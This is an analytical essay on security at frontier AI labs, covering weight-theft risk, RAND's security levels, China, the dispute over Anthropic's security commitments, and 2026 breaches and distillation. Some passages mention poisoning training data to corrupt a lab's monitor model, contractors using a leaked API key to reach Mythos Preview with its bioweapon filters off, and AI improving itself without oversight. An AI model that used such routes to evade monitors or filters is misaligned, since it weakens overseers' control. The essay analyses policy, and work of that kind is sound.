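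Governments can therefore help, especially with their knowledge of how states attack and their ability to test defences. But that doesn't mean a lab becomes secure once a government runs it.

### What would it cost?

Strict security slows down a lab's own staff, and critics worry most about the effect on safety research. Much of that research involves experiments on the most capable model available, such as testing whether researchers can monitor it, restrain it or train it to behave better. If a lab gives fewer people access to its best model, fewer can do this work. Those who still have access must wait for approvals, see fewer results from other teams, and may not be able to use the newest models as assistants.

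Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could suffer especially badly because its results may contain a lot of information about the weights. The SL5 standard lends this some support, since *Open Questions* includes whether the standard's methods for checking what runs on the chips will work for one branch of interpretability. Capabilities research faces many of the same obstacles, but it may lose less if safety researchers need broader access. People who make this argument don't necessarily oppose security. Some think protecting a technology that could cause extreme harm is well worth the delay.

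Aschenbrenner replied that American labs would do better to move at 90% of full speed and keep their secrets than to move at full speed and have everything stolen. This is plainly true if those are the alternatives, but the comparison assumes that theft is certain without security and impossible with it, and that security slows a lab by only a tenth. Thiergart, who wants labs to have SL5, called the loss of productivity from extreme compartmentalisation "prohibitive" but gave no figure.

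A simple model shows how much depends on those assumptions. Suppose that a lab's progress is worth 1 if nobody steals it and nothing if somebody does. Call the risk of theft without extra security *p*, the risk with it *q*, and the lab's remaining speed *s*. Security then pays if

*s*(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *q* < 1 − (1 − *p*)/*s*.

If the risk of theft is 50% without security, and security slows the lab by 10%, security is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk to below 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44%, which is a small reduction. If security halves the lab's speed, even perfect security only breaks even. The table gives this threshold for various slowdowns.

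| Risk without security | 10% slowdown | 25% slowdown | 50% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | Never pays |
| 90% | 89% | 87% | 80% |

Security can be worthwhile only if the slowdown it causes is smaller than the original risk of theft. Someone who thinks China will almost certainly steal an unprotected model should accept even a 50% slowdown, while someone who puts the risk at 25% should reject it. So people who argue about the slowdown may really disagree about the risk of theft. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness cites an FBI director's statement that China's hacking operation is bigger than those of every major nation combined. This suggests that the risk is substantial, but we can't infer from it whether the risk is 50% or 90%.

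The model's main weakness is its assumption that theft destroys all the value of a lab's progress. A lab can still use a model that China has stolen. If theft destroyed only half the value, a 10% slowdown would have to cut the risk of theft from 50% to below 33% to be worthwhile, instead of below 44%. But terrorists with a stolen model could do damage far beyond the value of the lab's work, which would make security worth more.

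The model also leaves out deadlines. A project that takes four years at full speed takes more than five months longer at 90% speed. A lab with a three-month lead would therefore lose it to a rival that doesn't rely on theft. Security also slows a rival that does, so the lab's lead over that rival might even grow.

A company that tightens security alone also slows down while its competitors continue at full speed. Each lab may therefore wait for the others to go first, even if the country would gain from better security everywhere. This is a real argument for government action, but common rules or incentives could solve the problem without a government project. Thiergart suggested offering cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to labs that reach a given security level.

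The SL5 Task Force's plan would delay much of the burden. A lab would prepare the buildings and equipment now and accept the harshest working conditions only when its models justified them. But the lab might decide too late. Six months is a long time if a state is already inside the network, and a lab can't take back algorithmic secrets that have leaked.

### Does the race with China justify it?

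Some critics would accept strict security but reject Aschenbrenner's reason for it. They argue that calling AI a matter of national survival makes governments act as if it were, which could help cause the race he forecasts. Leaders who believe that losing means destruction can justify emergency measures, secrecy and haste, and they come to see options such as a joint international project or an agreed pause as naive. Chinese leaders would draw the same conclusion from watching the Americans.

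There is some historical support for these critics. After the Second World War, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the plan failed amid mutual distrust and an arms race followed. During the Cold War, American officials believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Countries did much better at protecting the ozone layer, when they treated its depletion as a shared danger.

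It is hard to tell how much the framing mattered in these cases. No country expected to gain military supremacy by destroying the ozone layer, whereas atomic bombs gave power to whoever had them. Perhaps governments talk about national security when cooperation is already difficult. The cases show that a race can grow out of false beliefs, but not that a different description of AI would have prevented one.

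If superintelligence would be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons, as Aschenbrenner argues, then China has a strong reason to stop the United States from building it first. It might sabotage data centres or, in the worst case, start a war. A crash project run by the US government would make the threat to China more obvious to Beijing than work at several private companies would. Better security could also add to China's incentive to attack, because a state that can no longer copy a model may decide to destroy it.

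Someone who believes the premises therefore can't treat a national project as purely defensive. Some people who warn about a bid for AI dominance still think that superintelligence is unavoidably a security matter and that governments must be involved. They propose deterrence instead, in which each state holds back because it knows its rivals could respond.

Kannegieter (2024) instead challenged the deadline, arguing in *AI Timelines and National Security* that AGI by 2027 was unlikely because models could not reason, would run short of good data and kept inventing facts. Much of his evidence is now out of date. In July 2024 the best model scored 43% on a set of abstract puzzles on which humans averaged 84%, and he took this as a sign that models did not grasp underlying rules. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) wrote in *Contra Scott on SURA* that by November 2026 AI had gone from chatbots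 to proving the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

Kannegieter's point about policy has lasted better. He warned that leaders who believe they have three years to win an existential contest could justify almost anything, including nationalising labs and shutting out foreign researchers, and that such moves might stifle the work needed to make AI safe. Extra time would also allow progress on safety and on trust between countries. But a later date for AGI is not a reason to avoid building secure data centres, since it makes them more likely to be ready by then.

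Security would also keep weights from terrorists and rogue states, whatever happens with China. The Mythos tests suggest that a thief who ran such a model without restrictions could quickly find flaws in other people's systems. Protection short of SL5 would help, because it reduces the number of groups able to steal a model. Even if China or Russia stole one, it would have its own reasons to keep the copy away from terrorists.

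Thiergart argued that security would matter even if China caught up. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, progress could become so fast that a developer who lost a few weeks to sabotage might never recover. Two evenly matched countries would then have a strong incentive to sabotage each other. Limits on outgoing data, which are central to RAND's design, don't prevent this. Training requires bringing in a lot of data, and an attacker could hide something harmful in it, for example to corrupt a model that the lab uses to monitor other models.

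In his *Quick takes*, Peter Jordan questioned the consensus that better security is an improvement. He began by imagining a world in which anyone could easily steal any model. Companies would then have less reason to spend billions on training one, which might slow the race. But weak security is a reckless way to slow it, because everyone, including the most dangerous groups, would have whatever models did get built.

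The argument that security protects time for safety work is harder to dismiss. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) set out a fallback plan in case the world fails to agree on a global pause. The leading companies that take safety seriously would stop together for as long as their joint lead allowed, with two months and six months among his examples. They would spend that time on alignment, which means making AI systems do what their makers intend. Vitalik objected that in practice this amounts to the familiar argument that "we are the good guys" and so should go faster. Whether or not that objection is right, the plan depends on security, because the companies would lose their lead if a rival stole the leading model.

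Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, used the same weakness to argue that the US should not let its labs push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. Cybersecurity startups have broken into some labs within hours, so a state could probably do the same. Labs say that they must stay ahead of China, but if China stole an automated AI researcher, America would lose its advantage when it mattered most.

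Aschenbrenner foresaw this choice between pausing and building models that China could steal, and he wanted a crash security effort to avoid it. Harjas would pause if the effort is not finished in time. The better policy depends largely on how fast China can advance without theft. A pause would do the US little harm and protect a valuable lead if China is years behind, but if China is only months behind, a pause until 2028, when the SL5 team hopes to have shown how to reach SL5, could give away the lead it was meant to protect. A lower standard than SL5 would shorten the pause but leave the labs vulnerable to the attackers Harjas and Aschenbrenner fear most.

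## Lab security and Aschenbrenner's forecasts since 2024

How long such a pause would last depends on how secure the labs already are. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below SL3, the level that should stop criminal groups and insiders (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). If the sources are right, both companies remain exposed to standard (OC4) and top-priority (OC5) state operations.

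### Where the labs stand on RAND's scale

Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account, and Anthropic disputed it. The company said that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Many differences between SL2 and SL3 are hard to see from outside, such as whether staff can read the weights directly or whether two people must approve a change to sensitive code. An outside assessor could miss a weakness as easily as a defence, so the lack of access makes the rating less certain but does not show that it is too low.

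Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the labs were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) lists the remedies she named: the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. SL4 and SL5 add measures of this kind, which could slow the development of new models.

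Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She saw a mismatch between what they say about the risks and what they spend on security. RAND thanks her among the experts who contributed to its 2024 study, so her opinion is not an independent check on RAND's approach.

Anthropic's description of its security is close to the rating it disputes. According to Faisal, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, conceded that security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It treated sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer met that bar. Excluding some insiders may help explain a rating just below SL3, since RAND expects SL3 to deal with insiders as well as criminals.

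The labs have probably improved since 2024, when Google DeepMind put itself at level 0 of its own scale and RAND found that frontier labs had not fully adopted even its urgent measures. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff at OpenAI. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies in general at roughly SL3. But RAND published no ratings of individual labs in 2024, so nobody can say exactly how much they have improved.

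The labs' models have become more tempting to steal. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that unreleased models from both companies found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems that protect information online. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that such discoveries were a "significant threat". US authorities said that the threat was neither immediate nor widespread, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). Still, a state that has been storing other countries' encrypted messages would want a model that could help to read them. This makes an OC5 operation more likely, so a lab can become less safe even if its security level stays the same.

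### The dispute over Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic's exclusions had already led to an argument about whether it was keeping its promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, includes a security standard called ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's SL3. A company that meets ASL-3 should be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights, including criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The policy excludes sophisticated insiders and states that develop new attacks for a particular target.

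*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* applied this list to the cloud companies whose machines run Claude. The argument goes as follows:

1. Anthropic has promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Its weights sit on machines in data centres that other companies run, including Amazon and Google.
3. It is extremely difficult to stop someone with unlimited physical access to a machine from copying its memory.
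4. A competent espionage team at a cloud company could therefore take the weights, so Anthropic is probably not meeting its standard.

Anthropic's side replied that the policy does not cover this threat, and that an update of 14 May had made this clear. The critic answered that this meant Anthropic was calling hundreds of people at other companies "sophisticated insiders", and that nobody would guess this from reading the policy.

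The critic's argument about the wording is stronger. A team of spies employed by a cloud provider fits both a group that the policy includes and one that it excludes, so a reader cannot tell which rule applies. This ambiguity does not make a theft likely. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and would lose a great deal if their staff stole from a customer, although an employee working for a foreign government might not care about those losses. The technical claim in step 3 is also sound for current hardware. The SL5 Task Force ran into the same difficulty, because chip makers' guarantees exclude physical attacks.

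Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* reports that Anthropic weakened its safety commitments in 2026 and acknowledged that competitive pressure was a reason. This supports Aschenbrenner's doubt that companies will pay for state-proof security on their own, at least while their rivals don't.

### What intruders have reached

In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used one of Anthropic's models to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Companies use these programmes to learn about flaws from friendly hackers before hostile ones find them.

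The episode exposed a weakness in OpenAI's outer defences that a hostile team might also have found. It is much weaker evidence about the security of the weights, because a lab that follows RAND's advice keeps them behind further barriers. It also raises a question about RAND's classes of attacker, since an OC3 operation has ten experienced professionals and Hacktron got in with three people and an AI model. If AI lets small teams do the work of larger ones, a lab that was safe from criminals in 2024 may no longer be.

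In October, testers got into Anthropic's workplace messaging service, Slack, through flaws in other companies' products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called this the scariest of the recent hacks and noted that OpenAI also relies on Slack. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. If researchers discuss a new training method in their messages, an intruder can read about it without having to copy a terabyte file, which is one reason Aschenbrenner worried about secrets before weights.

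Labs have also been exposed through their suppliers. Hackers stole private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, and auctioned it, according to CAIS's *AISN 71 cyberattacks and datacenter moratorium bill*. The stolen data may be worth billions of dollars. RAND's security levels do not cover training data, so a lab could reach a high level and still lose very valuable data through a vendor.

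Contractors at other data suppliers used Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few of them exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

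Anthropic could end the access that quickly because the contractors had no copy of the model. A Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's model for hacking in September 2025 had no copy either. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company detected and disrupted the operation. The case is evidence that Chinese state hackers find American models useful, which gives them a motive for theft. If they stole Anthropic's model, the company could not monitor their copy or switch it off.

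OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error. The leak also exposed internal plans, but the code was for the tool, not the model it runs on.

### Why distillation is different

The OECD page also covers Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms used large networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation does not require access to the original model's weights. The copier needs only an account, or thousands of accounts if the owner limits the use of each one.

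DeepSeek faced the same accusation after it released its R1 model in January 2025, and SiliconANGLE reports that the episode sped up OpenAI's security measures. According to Transformer, researchers later found signs that Chinese companies had improved two models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, using American models' reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that some models write before they answer. The researchers called their results "suggestive but inconclusive".

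Distillation can save a company a lot of work, but it gives the copier something different from a stolen file or a stolen method:

| | Distillation | Stolen weights | Stolen methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | An imitation of some abilities | The model itself | Ways to train better models |
| Models at risk | Those that outsiders can query | Any the thief can reach, including unreleased ones | Future models |
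| What the copier still needs | A model to train, and chips to train it | Chips to run it, and its architecture | Chips, data and engineers |
| Chance for the lab to notice | Fairly good, from account activity | Depends on its monitoring | Poor, if the secret leaks in conversation |

The defences differ too, because air-gapped data centres would not stop distillation of a model that still answers customers' questions. A lab can look for suspicious accounts, limit their use or hide the reasoning traces, but each measure can inconvenience honest customers. A distilled copy also cannot easily overtake the original in the way Aschenbrenner feared. He was most concerned about a stolen model that could automate AI research, and a lab might keep such a model internal, where distillers cannot query it.

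### Whether a state has already stolen weights

None of these episodes is a confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier lab's weights. Harris and Harris had relayed lab insiders' claims that such thefts were routine, but without technical evidence.

The absence of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that no models have been stolen. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a security official at one lab was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who had heard this from an insider, were puzzled that anyone expected thieves to show off what they had stolen. A government could keep a stolen model for its own hackers or researchers, and it would never appear on a public ranking.

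How much the silence should reassure us depends on how often a theft would become public. Suppose that someone in 2024 gave a 30% chance to a state stealing frontier weights by the end of 2026. If the public would hear about only one theft in ten, hearing nothing lowers the estimate to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 28%.

If the public would hear about four thefts in five, the same lack of public reports lowers the probability to about 8%. The first case is closer to the truth if RAND's interviewees were right that most well-resourced state attacks stay secret.

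Developers have little legal obligation to report stolen weights. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires them to report a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A quiet theft by an intelligence service would probably cause neither for a long time. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring large developers to report any theft of a covered model's weights to a government agency within 15 days of discovering it, though thefts that developers never discovered would still go unreported.

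### How the forecasts have held up

Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that the labs would leak the key breakthroughs behind AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and the public evidence neither confirms nor refutes his forecast. The intrusions into messaging systems show that secrets were accessible, but not that China took them.

Aschenbrenner's related prediction, that China would be stuck without the American methods, has proved less accurate. He was especially concerned about reinforcement learning. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason with reinforcement learning in September 2024 and kept the details secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and published a paper that made its training method available to anyone. DeepSeek may have learned something from a leak or from ChatGPT's outputs,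 but its researchers may also have worked the method out themselves. Either way, China had it within months.

Chinese models have also come closer to American ones overall. OODA Loop's *China has matched Anthropic in cybersecurity resetting AI race* reports that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai matched the latest American models at finding security flaws but trailed them on other tasks. Aschenbrenner expected theft to erase the American lead. Distillation, published research and China's own progress could all have narrowed it without theft, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. The narrower gap weakens the case for secrecy as a way to stay years ahead, but not the case for protecting a model that is only a few months ahead, if those months matter as much as he thought.

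His timetable for the technology looks much better. The year he gave for AGI, 2027, has not yet arrived, but AI models are already finding weaknesses in encryption. Faisal also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned about progress towards AI systems that improve themselves without human oversight. But the labs' security is far below what Aschenbrenner said they would need by 2027. If SL4 takes at least 18 months to two years to reach, as an expert told Harris and Harris, a lab that began in December 2026 would finish in mid-2028 at the earliest.

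### What the government has done

Aschenbrenner expected the US to have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. As of December 2026, there is little sign of one. The government has prosecuted Ding and sanctioned his business network, and intelligence agencies have tested Anthropic's Mythos model on their own classified systems. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory on distillation. But the companies still own the models, employ the staff and decide how well to guard the weights. Rosen's request that the government share classified threat assessments and expertise with the labs suggests that the labs are not getting enough of either.

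The legal requirements are modest as well. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models, but does not set a minimum level of protection. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argued in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's decisions about how to apply the law could influence other governments. At the federal level, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the current system, in which companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check that they comply.

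Anthropic's proposals would also leave the labs in private hands. They cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to run a security programme that protects against outsiders and insiders, and test it regularly by trying to break in. They would tell an agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had fixed them. Government agencies might later run some of the tests themselves or jointly with the companies.

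The security programme would have to be "scaled to the consequences of compromise", but Anthropic does not specify a level on RAND's scale. The protection required would therefore depend largely on how the agency interpreted that phrase. If the agency decided that stolen models could do catastrophic harm, it could demand protection from the sophisticated insiders and state attackers that Anthropic's own safeguards leave out, but if it accepted the labs' current practices, it would require little more than SL3.
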